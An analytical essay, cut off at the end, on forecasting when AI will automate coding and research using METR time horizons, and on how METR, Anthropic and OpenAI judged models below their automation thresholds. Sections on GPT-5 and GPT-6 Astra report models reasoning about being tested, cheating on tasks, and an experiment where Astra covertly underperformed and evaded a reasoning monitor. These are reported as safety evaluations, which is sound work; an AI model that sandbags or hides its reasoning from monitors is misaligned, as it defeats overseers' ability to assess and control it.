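The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast in December 2025 with a larger model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, which has to replace a company's human coders but doesn't have to be 30 times as fast.

The model uses time horizons to work out how capable an Automated Coder would have to be. It measures capability as effective compute, the amount of computing power a developer would need to train an equally good model with today's methods. The calculation has three steps:

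1. Plot METR's 80% horizons against the effective compute of each model.
2. Extend the trend to the horizon that an Automated Coder is supposed to need, and read off the effective compute at that point.
3. Simulate when a leading company will have that much effective compute, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI that speeds up research.

Lifland's median requirement was now about 125 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts for the project, chose three years. A commenter on the model called both figures "complete overkill" for automating coding to the point where experiments and research judgement became the bottleneck. One of the forecasters agreed about the 125 years and said this was a large part of why he had set his own figure lower. Another commenter defended such long horizons as allowing for tacit knowledge, which experienced staff have but nobody has written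 down.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he considered enough from three years to one. The AI Futures Project attributed the change to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, so no measurement near one year or three years prompted the change. It was reasonable for Kokotajlo to revise his guess after seeing what a model with such a short horizon could do, but the revision shows that the requirement depends on the forecaster's general impression of current models.

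Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Cutting the required horizon from three years to one explains only part of this shift, since it removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which takes 15 months off ten doublings.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to derive a horizon from estimates of uplift instead. The AI Futures Project's median estimate at the start of 2026 was that AI gave companies the equivalent of 1.6 times as many software engineers. Under Kwa's simplifying assumptions, this meant AI had automated 37.5% of the work (1 − 1/1.6). He assumed that the share was at most 20% a year earlier and that horizons grew about eightfold in between. Extending this trend along an S-shaped curve, he calculated that AI would automate 95% of AI research and development at a horizon of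 14 years.

The answer is very sensitive to the uplift estimate. A member of the AI Futures Project told Kwa that the figure should have been 1.8, not 1.6. With that one change, the calculated horizon is about one year. Kwa acknowledged that nobody yet had hard data on uplift.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project considered it unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or even "whether any finite value would". An AI might keep improving at tasks that a program can score but still lack a skill engineers need, such as working out what a colleague wants, in which case no horizon on the suite would be long enough. The project kept time horizons as one of three ways to set the requirement, but gave more weight to estimates of coding uplift.

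| Who proposed it | Horizon | Success rate | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues (2025) | Tens of hours | 50% | Substantial automation of AI research |
| Kwa and colleagues (2025) | 167 hours | 50% | Software AI with great economic value or potential for harm |
| Jurkovic (April 2025) | 1.5 months | 80% | Superhuman coder |
| Lifland (April 2025) | 10 years | 80% | Superhuman coder |
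| Lifland (December 2025) | About 125 years | 80% | Automated Coder |
| Kokotajlo (December 2025) | 3 years | 80% | Automated Coder |
| Kokotajlo (April 2026) | 1 year | 80% | Automated Coder |
| Kwa (2026) | 14 years, or about 1 year with the corrected uplift | Not given | 95% of AI research and development |

### Coding and the rest of the job

A horizon long enough for a coding milestone could be longer or shorter than the one needed to replace an entry-level researcher. An Automated Coder has to do the work of a company's best engineers, while an entry-level researcher writes simpler code. But the researcher also has to interpret results and decide what to try next, which the definition of an Automated Coder leaves out.

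The AI Futures Project calls the missing skill research taste, meaning how well someone chooses research directions, selects experiments and learns from them. Its model has a separate milestone for an AI that matches the best human researcher's taste and makes all human researchers unnecessary. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected this milestone to come about a year after the Automated Coder.

An entry-level researcher needs much less taste than that. When Kokotajlo checked the model with his own settings, AI reached the taste of a median AI company researcher at about the time it made coding ten times as fast. On those assumptions, an Automated Coder would probably have enough taste for a junior job. Lifland and Jurkovic made a similar guess about the superhuman coder, although their definition didn't require such taste.

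There is little evidence to check these guesses against. Brendan Halstead, the project's third forecaster, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste. But the tasks had verifiable answers, while junior researchers often choose between experiments without ever learning how the rejected ones would have turned out.

### Extrapolating the 80% horizon

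METR estimated in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. This is a better starting point than its 50% horizon, for which METR could give only a lower bound, though both come from the same fitted curve. Reaching a horizon of H hours takes log2(H/3.1) doublings. The table uses doubling times of 89 days, the fastest METR has published, and four months, which several later sources give.

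| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Date if horizons double every 89 days | Date if they double every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 5.8 | October 2027 | April 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | August 2028 | June 2029 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | January 2029 | December 2029 |

Raising the required horizon from one month to three years, a factor of 36, delays the date by 15 to 20 months. So if growth stays this fast, forecasters who disagree greatly about the requirement can still expect fairly close dates.

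AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calculated in 2025 that horizons would reach a year around 2035 if they doubled every seven months. The table puts this at least six years earlier, mainly because it assumes that horizons double nearly twice as fast.

Both April 2026 medians are earlier than a constant doubling time would imply. Kokotajlo assumed a required horizon of one year and a doubling time of four months. At that rate, the trend would reach one year in June 2029, about a year after his median of mid-2028. Lifland assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months. If he still required a horizon of 125 years, the trend would reach it in June 2032, two years after his median of mid-2030.

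Both forecasters got earlier dates because their model allows growth to speed up. AI can speed up the research that produces better AI, and each doubling of the horizon can be easier than the one before. The forecasts also cover companies' internal AI models, which may be ahead of the ones METR has measured. In the AI 2027 forecast, this difference changed the date by only about a month.

The medians moved slightly earlier in August. That month, Halstead published his first forecast, giving a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model with his settings gave 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought was too confident. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without pauses or regulation.

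The table's dates also assume that the required horizon already allows for the difference between METR's tasks and real work. Lifland's long requirements allow for it, but METR's one-month marker doesn't. If horizons are 14 times shorter on real research than on METR's tasks, as the comparison with OpenAI's data suggested at 50% success, the trend would reach the one-month marker in July 2029 instead of April 2028. If the 80% horizon on real research has barely grown, as Naam's reading of OpenAI's data suggests, the dates don't apply to research work.

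### Why each doubling might get easier

With superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale.

The main argument for superexponential growth is that general skills carry over to longer tasks. The AI Futures Project uses the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over twenty years without any special skill for twenty-year projects. He needed the skills for each stage, such as writing a website, raising money and hiring people, and the ability to learn and combine new skills and change his plans when something failed. The same abilities would have served him on a longer project. An AI should therefore need many more new skills to go from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, although both are increases of about a hundred thousand times.

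Greenblatt also argues that an AI that is general enough and can keep noticing and fixing its own mistakes can work for any length of time. According to Redwood Research, he thinks 50% horizons are already growing superexponentially on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

For example, suppose an agent makes an average of one serious mistake per hour of human working time, and any mistake it doesn't repair ruins the task. If it repairs 90% of its mistakes, its 80% horizon is 2.2 hours. At 99%, the horizon is 22 hours, and at 99.9% it is 223 hours, or more than a month of full-time work. If the agent repaired every mistake, its horizon would be unlimited.

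Each doubling of this agent's horizon requires halving the share of mistakes that it fails to repair. Growth is superexponential only if each halving comes sooner than the last. This may happen if checking one's work is a general skill that improves across all tasks at once, but it may not if the remaining mistakes are the hardest to notice, such as a wrong assumption that no test exposes.

Growth could also slow if developers have to train AI on many tasks of each new length, because progress would get more expensive as the tasks get longer. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a 10% chance that doublings would take longer over time for reasons like this. Lifland gave 45% to superexponential growth and 45% to a constant doubling time, while Jurkovic gave them 40% and 50%.

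### Can a time horizon be infinite?

The AI Futures Project also argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. AI's horizon would then be infinite, and a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. Kwa and colleagues accepted the principle in 2025, writing that an AI would have an infinite horizon at a given success rate if it could complete every task human experts can with at least that rate of success. The long-term trend would therefore have to be faster than exponential, they wrote.

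A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a superintelligence would be a finite system, whose horizon might grow from ten years to a hundred or a thousand but would still be finite. The project replied that exponential trends are generally much more common than superexponential ones, but that a superexponential trend is right for METR's data in particular.

The disagreement depends partly on what a horizon means. METR measures whether an agent succeeds but doesn't compare its success rate with a person's. As long as the agent's success rate keeps falling towards zero as tasks get longer, its horizon is finite. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged this in a footnote and pointed out that the success rate of METR's human testers also fell on longer tasks. They thought horizons might still become extremely long, which would give some support to superexponential growth.

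Under Kokotajlo's different definition, a company should use an AI for coding tasks much shorter than its horizon and hire a person for much longer ones. If AI is better than people at tasks of every length, this horizon is infinite, even if both usually fail at ten-year projects. The argument from infinity works for this definition, but the forecasts extrapolate METR's published horizons, which use absolute success rates.

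### What superexponential growth does to the dates

Lifland and Jurkovic made each doubling 10% shorter than the previous one in the superexponential version of their forecast. If the first doubling takes d months, then n doublings take

d × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10d. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together take 36 more, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The next table applies this four-month case to the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview.

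| Required 80% horizon | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One month | April 2028 | November 2027 |
| One year | June 2029 | June 2028 |
| Three years | December 2029 | August 2028 |
| 125 years | October 2031 | February 2029 |
| Infinite | Never | September 2029 |

If the required horizon is one year, the superexponential trend reaches it in June 2028, close to Kokotajlo's median. The match is probably a coincidence, because his model has many more parts, but it shows that assuming superexponential growth could by itself explain why his median is a year earlier than the constant trend's date.

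Superexponential growth also makes the required horizon matter much less. Going from a one-month horizon to a 125-year horizon takes three and a half years under constant growth, but 15 months in the right-hand column.

The forecast also barely depends on how capable AI is at the start, which makes it hard to believe. In the AI 2027 version, the first doubling took 4.5 months, so the horizon would become infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028. That date would be the same whether the best AI in March 2025 could handle 15-minute tasks or only one-second tasks.

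Lifland answered that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the probability of superexponential growth, because the arguments for such growth are stronger at longer horizons. In May 2025 he revised the model so that this probability starts lower and rises as horizons grow. The revision moved the median date for a superhuman coder by five months.

### What the measurements show so far

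The data don't yet show which curve is right. An exponential curve fitted horizons up to early 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, but Kwa and colleagues noted that a gently superexponential curve looks almost exactly like an exponential one at first. A good exponential fit is therefore evidence against rapid acceleration, but not against gradual acceleration that becomes obvious only later.

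The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a critic of the AI 2027 forecast, objected that the AI Futures Project had not tested its models against actual data. Nearly a year after METR's paper, titotal thought that METR's exponential trend had held up well and that the superexponential prediction had not. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in December 2025 that the 80% horizon was growing more slowly than the median settings of its earlier model implied. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, this slower growth explained about 0.6 years of the delay in the project's forecast.

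Later data seem to fit the superexponential version better than a constant 4.5-month doubling time, but a constant doubling time of slightly under four months would fit just as well. The AI 2027 forecast started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. Fourteen months later, a 4.5-month doubling time would give 2 hours 10 minutes if it stayed constant, and 2 hours 54 minutes if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes. The comparison is loose because METR changed its task suite and its fitting method in the meantime.

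The shorter doubling times since 2024 are ambiguous for the same reason. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought it plausible but unlikely that they were the start of a rise towards infinity. Progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where nobody expects a superexponential trend. Higher spending on reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, could also explain the faster growth. Companies had begun to spend much more on it, but they can't keep increasing that spending at the same rate once it makes up most of their training costs, so he expected growth to slow again.

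Kokotajlo thus prefers a superexponential curve on theoretical grounds, not because the measurements show one. He may be right, but this one assumption, which the data can't test, changes the forecast by years.

### How far one parameter moves the forecast

In the AI Futures Project's model, the doubling difficulty growth factor sets how much easier each doubling gets. A value of 1 means every doubling needs the same increase in effective compute, and a lower value means each needs a smaller increase than the one before.

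Kwa warned in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this parameter could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A user set it to 1 on the model's website, left the other settings at their defaults, and got 2042. With Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, the same change delayed the date by five years, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time as well, the date was 2030.

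These ranges are much wider than those in the tables above because the model includes an assumed future slowdown in the growth of computing power and the supply of researchers, rather than extending today's growth indefinitely. The slowdown has little effect if horizons reach the requirement before it begins, but otherwise each remaining doubling takes longer than the last. The slowdown is much more likely to come first if the requirement is 125 years than if it is one year.

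Kwa concluded that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the parameter precisely. His model leaves them out and has 8 parameters instead of 33. It assumes no superexponential growth and projects that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. He puts little weight on the exact date because he based the settings on educated guesses and built the model in about 15 hours.

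The extreme dates may come partly from changing the growth parameter while keeping the required horizon fixed. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's model pointed out that an argument about how quickly horizons lengthen does not establish how quickly AI becomes useful for research. If horizons on METR's suite rise sharply because long tasks turn out to be not much harder than medium ones, then a 100-year horizon is a smaller achievement than it sounds, and the Automated Coder may need a longer horizon than forecasters thought.

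The project replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that an AI is an Automated Coder. But Kokotajlo had written that he wasn't sure he should keep the same requirement if he switched to an exponential trend, because he would then have to interpret horizons differently.

Changing the growth assumption and the required horizon together brings the forecast dates much closer to each other. A forecaster who expects a constant four-month doubling time and thinks a one-year horizon is enough gets June 2029. One who expects superexponential growth, and therefore requires a 125-year horizon, gets February 2029. Combining constant growth with the 125-year requirement gives October 2031, but a forecaster who does this would have to explain why AI needs such a long horizon if every doubling is as hard as the last.

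## How have developers and METR decided that the threshold was not reached?

Between August 2025 and September 2026, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI assessed new models and decided each time that the model fell short of their thresholds for automating AI research. METR relied heavily on time horizons in its first two decisions. By mid-2026, METR and both companies were relying mainly on other evidence.

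All these decisions concluded that a model had not reached the threshold, so they needed evidence about the most the model could do. A time horizon can provide this evidence as long as it is clearly too short for automating AI research, even if nobody knows what horizon would be long enough.

### GPT-5, August 2025

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its release. According to OpenAI's system card, METR thought GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, to sabotage AI development, or to keep itself running outside human control. METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3, and considered this level of capability far from sufficient for such risks. The system card doesn't give a horizon at which METR would have decided otherwise.

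A short time horizon is evidence that a model is below the threshold only if the model was trying and failed because of its own limits. METR found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed and was confident that faults in the tasks were not the cause. METR also had another AI model check GPT-5's written reasoning in 789 runs for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and the check found no clear evidence of it. But METR's staff noticed that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested, and in one run it correctly recognised METR's task of repairing scrambled embeddings.

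METR also used a checklist, introduced with this evaluation, to ask OpenAI about things METR couldn't observe, such as whether training had pushed the model to hide its reasoning. The answers increased METR's confidence, but they came from the company whose model it was assessing.

If METR had found a serious danger in its evaluation, the best time to act would already have passed, because the company could have been using the model internally and a thief could have stolen it. METR therefore added a margin, expecting its conclusions to hold for a further improvement no bigger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. That step lengthened the time horizon 1.5-fold, so another would bring it to about 3 hours 20 minutes. At the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper, this is about four months of progress.

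OpenAI separately decided that GPT-5 did not meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement, using six sets of software and research tasks rather than a time horizon. One set contained 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5 scored 2% on that set, so OpenAI could rule out that it was a capable research assistant without working out what score such an assistant would need.

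### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025

METR used time horizons most explicitly in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval: 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes). METR had previously defined its margin by how much models improve, but it considered this circular because such a margin doesn't show how soon models will exceed it. In this report, it instead stated the margin in calendar time and tried to cover the next six months of OpenAI's development.

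METR calculated a worst case in three steps:

1. It resampled its data at random many times. Each sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. It extended each sample's horizon forward at that sample's growth rate, as if the model had appeared 60 days before its actual release. This allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally.
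3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons.

The result was a worst-case 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

By a rough calculation, this projection was cautious. It covers about seven months, including the 60-day shift, so the horizon would have to double every three months to grow from 2 hours 42 minutes to 13 hours 25 minutes. If the model's true horizon was at the top of its confidence interval, doubling every 5.8 months would be enough, which is only a little faster than METR's original long-run trend. At a four-month doubling time, the 60-day shift alone lengthens the horizon by about 40%.

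METR thought most other ways of extending the trend would give less than 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its upper bound. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for an AI to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. Agents with horizons below this bound would probably fail more than half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a video game just by playing it, or setting up a language model service that keeps working when hardware fails.

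METR expected 80% horizons to be about a quarter as long as 50% horizons, so agents would also fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. It had found that agents did worse in practice than on software benchmarks. Some could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR thought agents this unreliable were unlikely to produce a tenfold speed-up, which would require agents that people hardly needed to check.

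The argument puts an upper limit on test results and then treats it as a rough upper limit on real work. The second step is reasonable for most research, where horizons seem to be shorter than on METR's suite. It is weaker for software tasks that are easy to check, for which Greenblatt later estimated horizons 20 times longer.

METR also looked for ways in which it could have underestimated the model:

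| Treatment of the data | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2 h 42 min |
| Leave out seven problematic tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Count cheating as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Do both | About 5 h 15 min |

The last estimate has an upper confidence limit of 17.4 hours, still below the 20-hour bound. Other software for running the agent didn't help. OpenAI's Codex scaffold seemed to do much worse than METR's, with a 50% horizon of less than an hour.

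METR could test the 20-hour claim directly on only two tasks, which it estimated would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. One was to write a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and the other was to build a text adventure game from a specification. The model and an early version of it failed all five attempts at each task, although one stargazing attempt got noticeably further than GPT-5 had.

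The main suite could not measure a horizon as long as 20 hours. To find its limit, METR imagined a composite agent that matched the best tested agent on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven problematic tasks. METR had reasons to think a 20-hour horizon was safe, but could not have reliably recognised a model with a horizon that long.

### Did the ceiling hold?

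Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May. Mythos Preview's horizon was above the worst case METR had projected for April, but both are Anthropic models, and METR had projected growth only for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours in June under METR's usual rule for cheating. This was still within the worst case projected for April, though METR didn't consider the measurement robust.

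The figures also come from different versions of the test. METR's newer version raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If it also raised the projected horizon by 55%, the worst case would be about 21 hours, or 17 hours after the largest cut that METR's March correction made to recent models. The lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview is just below both of these estimates, so it doesn't show that even Anthropic exceeded the projected range.

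The 20-hour bound has the same limitation, since it referred to one suite and one way of fitting the curve. It would have to be converted before anyone could use it with later measurements. It also allowed for surprises from only one company. An Anthropic model came close to the unadjusted worst case two months early, so a similar bound for the whole industry would have had to be higher.

### Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026

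Anthropic's checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour tasks had let the company argue that a model that failed these shorter tasks could not do an entry-level researcher's whole job. By February 2026, models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, so it could no longer rule this out by pointing to such failures.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4 at Anthropic) within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools.

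Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than the most reassuring one. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result after the follow-up was that 15 participants gave reassuring answers and one gave no direct answer.

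The most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee would have chosen it whether they saw a 1% or a 45% chance that the model could soon do an entry-level researcher's job. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have given Anthropic the same result. METR considered the options far too coarse to support a claim of very low risk, and recommended adding one such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

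Because Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, it could discover that someone had overestimated the model by misreading the question, but not that someone had underestimated it for the same reason. METR also thought employees might feel pressure to give a safer answer in a follow-up conversation. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed these five people strongly, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

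The survey's wording could have influenced the first answers as well. Anthropic told staff at the start that it would use the survey to rule the safety level in or out, and in the table with the main question it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could judge the model accurately, because its earlier trials had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. It especially doubted that they could judge how much better a model might perform with tools that nobody had built yet.

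METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to show this, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and data on its internal use, which helped, but METR still needed outside evidence.

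Part of that evidence came from METR's own evaluations, including its time horizon for the model. METR didn't say how long a horizon would have changed its conclusion, so the horizon served as background evidence rather than a cutoff. METR's review, published in May, also pointed out that people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it released the model in February.

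METR also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration of research. AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. A time horizon too short for a whole job would not rule this out either.

### Looking inside the companies

METR based its 60-day shift for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its own guess about how far ahead internal models might be, before OpenAI gave it confidential information on the subject. In early 2026, METR examined internal models directly for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this joint assessment of the AI agents they used internally.

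The assessment was about whether agents could start running without their company's knowledge or permission, not whether they could automate research, but it also covered how well they did research work. METR found that the agents did significant engineering at the companies. When progress was easy to check, such as in reimplementing a program or searching for security flaws, they completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an opponent's moves.

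METR based its capability findings on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents could do this for programs that would take people weeks to recreate.

A few months earlier, METR had listed rebuilding a video game among the tasks longer than 20 hours that agents would probably fail more than half the time. The MirrorCode results show that a 20-hour bound on METR's usual tasks didn't apply to all software work, though they don't directly contradict METR's prediction, because the programs and the scoring differ. By this point, agents' weak judgement was a better reason to doubt that they could replace a researcher than the length of the tasks they could complete.

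### GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR had no robust estimate of its time horizon. Even the lowest estimate had a confidence interval that reached 40 hours, so METR could no longer say that the horizon was below 20 hours.

METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. Based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it believed that the model was not significantly better than other leading models at software and research.

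METR's argument for GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker than its argument of November 2025. In the earlier argument, METR measured a model, checked that it was on trend and compared the projected horizon with a fixed limit. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used the trend itself as a reason to think the model's capabilities were unexceptional. The test should detect a model that breaks the trend, which an argument based on the trend can't do. OpenAI's benchmark scores provide a more independent check, but they came from the model's developer.

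The conclusion also compares the model with its competitors instead of with the job. That comparison is reassuring only if the other leading models are safely below the threshold. This was a reasonable belief in June 2026, when none of them had visibly replaced a company's researchers. But if all leading models improved together, each could approach the threshold without being better than its rivals.

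METR worked under confidentiality agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies could have stopped it from publishing conclusions that drew on private information. METR says it didn't change its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI's review, and that Anthropic removed nothing from the review of Opus 4.6. METR still warns readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight.

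### Claude Opus 5, July 2026

Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5 fell short of the threshold mainly because the company's pace of progress had not shown a sustained doubling and the model could not replace its staff, especially senior staff. A time horizon was not one of its main reasons.

Checking whether the pace of progress has doubled tests directly for the effect that the threshold describes, so a company doesn't have to infer from test scores which jobs AI can do. However, the company can confirm that a doubling is sustained only after it has lasted for some time. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR had recommended watching for earlier warning signs, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency and in spending on the various inputs to AI research.

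The emphasis on senior staff also makes the second reason less informative about the entry-level threshold that Anthropic had dropped, because a model could fall well short of an experienced researcher and still do everything an entry-level researcher does.

### OpenAI's decisions up to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI repeatedly found that its models were below its High threshold for self-improvement, which describes an AI as useful to every researcher as a capable mid-career assistant. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported this in July for all three GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI concluded the same about the versions it released in August.

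By then, GPT-5.6 Sol was doing some AI development work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI gave Sol a short prompt, and Sol found training settings, selected the chips and ran the script for the later stage of Luna's training. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later qualified this account. The episode is compatible with OpenAI's conclusion that the threshold was not reached, because a model can do one part of AI development without being as useful as a research engineer across the whole job.

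OpenAI had also replaced some of its tests. Models were close to saturating one software benchmark. Another test, made up of problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects, turned out to include some that nobody could have solved under the test conditions. GPT-5 had scored 2% on that test, and the unsolvable problems may partly explain its low score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five newer tests. In one, the model must speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip. In another, it has five hours to improve an existing model. The five-hour limit applies to the agent's working time, so it is not a task length in METR's sense.

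The test closest to a time horizon measurement uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. Experienced researchers took hours to days to fix these bugs. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41. OpenAI considered this below the level that would indicate High capability.

Astra's score does not establish a time horizon for research in general, because the test covers only debugging and each bug has a known solution. OpenAI chose debugging partly because it involves searching through a lot of information without building new infrastructure, so agents may become good at it before they master the rest of a researcher's job. If the score were read as a time horizon, it would mean that Astra was nearly 80% reliable on research tasks lasting hours to days, far beyond the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview.

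OpenAI was similarly cautious about the small training task, on which Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI noted that this result doesn't show that Astra could design and run the training of a leading model. The tests support OpenAI's view that important skills remained unproven. They are weaker evidence that Astra lacked those skills, because OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do. Better tools or longer runs might reveal more ability.

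Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, also became harder to rule out. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a software benchmark and hide this from an AI monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught none of the cases. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, it caught fewer than 11% of Astra's cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

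OpenAI had told the model to behave this way, so the experiment is not evidence that Astra deliberately failed its research tests. But METR's rule-outs in 2025 relied partly on finding no signs of sandbagging in the models' reasoning, and the same check would be much less reassuring for Astra.

The system card does contain one time horizon, which the UK AI Security Institute measured on mathematics problems that Astra solved without writing out its reasoning. The horizon was 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The institute used the measurement to judge how much reasoning the model could do without a monitor seeing it, and OpenAI did not use it in its decision about self-improvement.

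### Why no horizon has triggered a threshold

The table shows how each decision used time horizons.

| Decision | Use of a time horizon | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5 (August 2025) | Current level, plus a margin for one more improvement | Horizon, reasoning traces and OpenAI's assurances |
| OpenAI on GPT-5 (August 2025) | None | Low scores on research and software tests |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Ceiling of 20 hours for the next six months | Projected horizon and the gap between tests and real work |
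| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | None; task lengths served only as an earlier checkpoint | Survey of 16 employees |
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6 (May 2026) | Background evidence | Its own evaluations and the model's public record |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Measured, but not robust enough to use | OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend |
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Not among its two main reasons | No sustained doubling of progress; model can't replace senior staff |
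| OpenAI on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra (July to September 2026) | None | Newer tests of research tasks |

No one in these cases named a horizon that would have meant the threshold had been reached. METR considered a 20-hour horizon safe. A model with a 21-hour horizon would have been outside the range METR's argument covered, but it would not automatically have counted as dangerous.

To decide that a threshold had been reached, evaluators would need a horizon they considered long enough for automating AI research, and the proposed horizons are much longer than the 20-hour ceiling METR uses to rule the threshold out. METR assumes that 80% horizons are four times shorter than 50% horizons, so its ceiling corresponds to an 80% horizon of 5 hours. The shortest 80% horizon that forecasters have proposed for a superhuman coder is Jurkovic's 1.5 months, or about 250 working hours. Getting from 5 hours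 to 250 takes 5.6 doublings, which is nearly two years at four months each. During that time, a horizon would be too long for METR to rule the threshold out and too short to meet even the least demanding of those forecasts.

The best models were entering this range just as METR's suite ran out of tasks that were hard enough. Longer tasks would let METR measure the models' horizons again, but even if it precisely measured a horizon of 100 hours, developers would still have to decide whether an agent with that horizon could do a researcher's job. METR could rule out the threshold for stronger models by arguing for a ceiling above 20 hours. Its 2025 argument relied on agents being unreliable and doing worse on real work than on tests, so METR would need new evidence that both were still true of much stronger models.

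## Can measured speed-up replace the time horizon as a yardstick?

A time horizon does not convert directly into a research speed-up. To convert it, METR would need to know how long people spend prompting an agent, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves, across tasks of different lengths and agents with different time horizons. That would require screen recordings or detailed software logs. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project avoided the problem by basing its forecast on coding uplift instead, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's software engineers.

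The project gave uplift more weight than time horizons for two reasons. Its forecasters are less uncertain about how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than about the horizon it would need. They also expect uplift growth to be closer to exponential as models improve, so the forecast date depends less on whether each doubling gets easier. They acknowledge that horizons are easier to measure.

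### A forecast from three numbers

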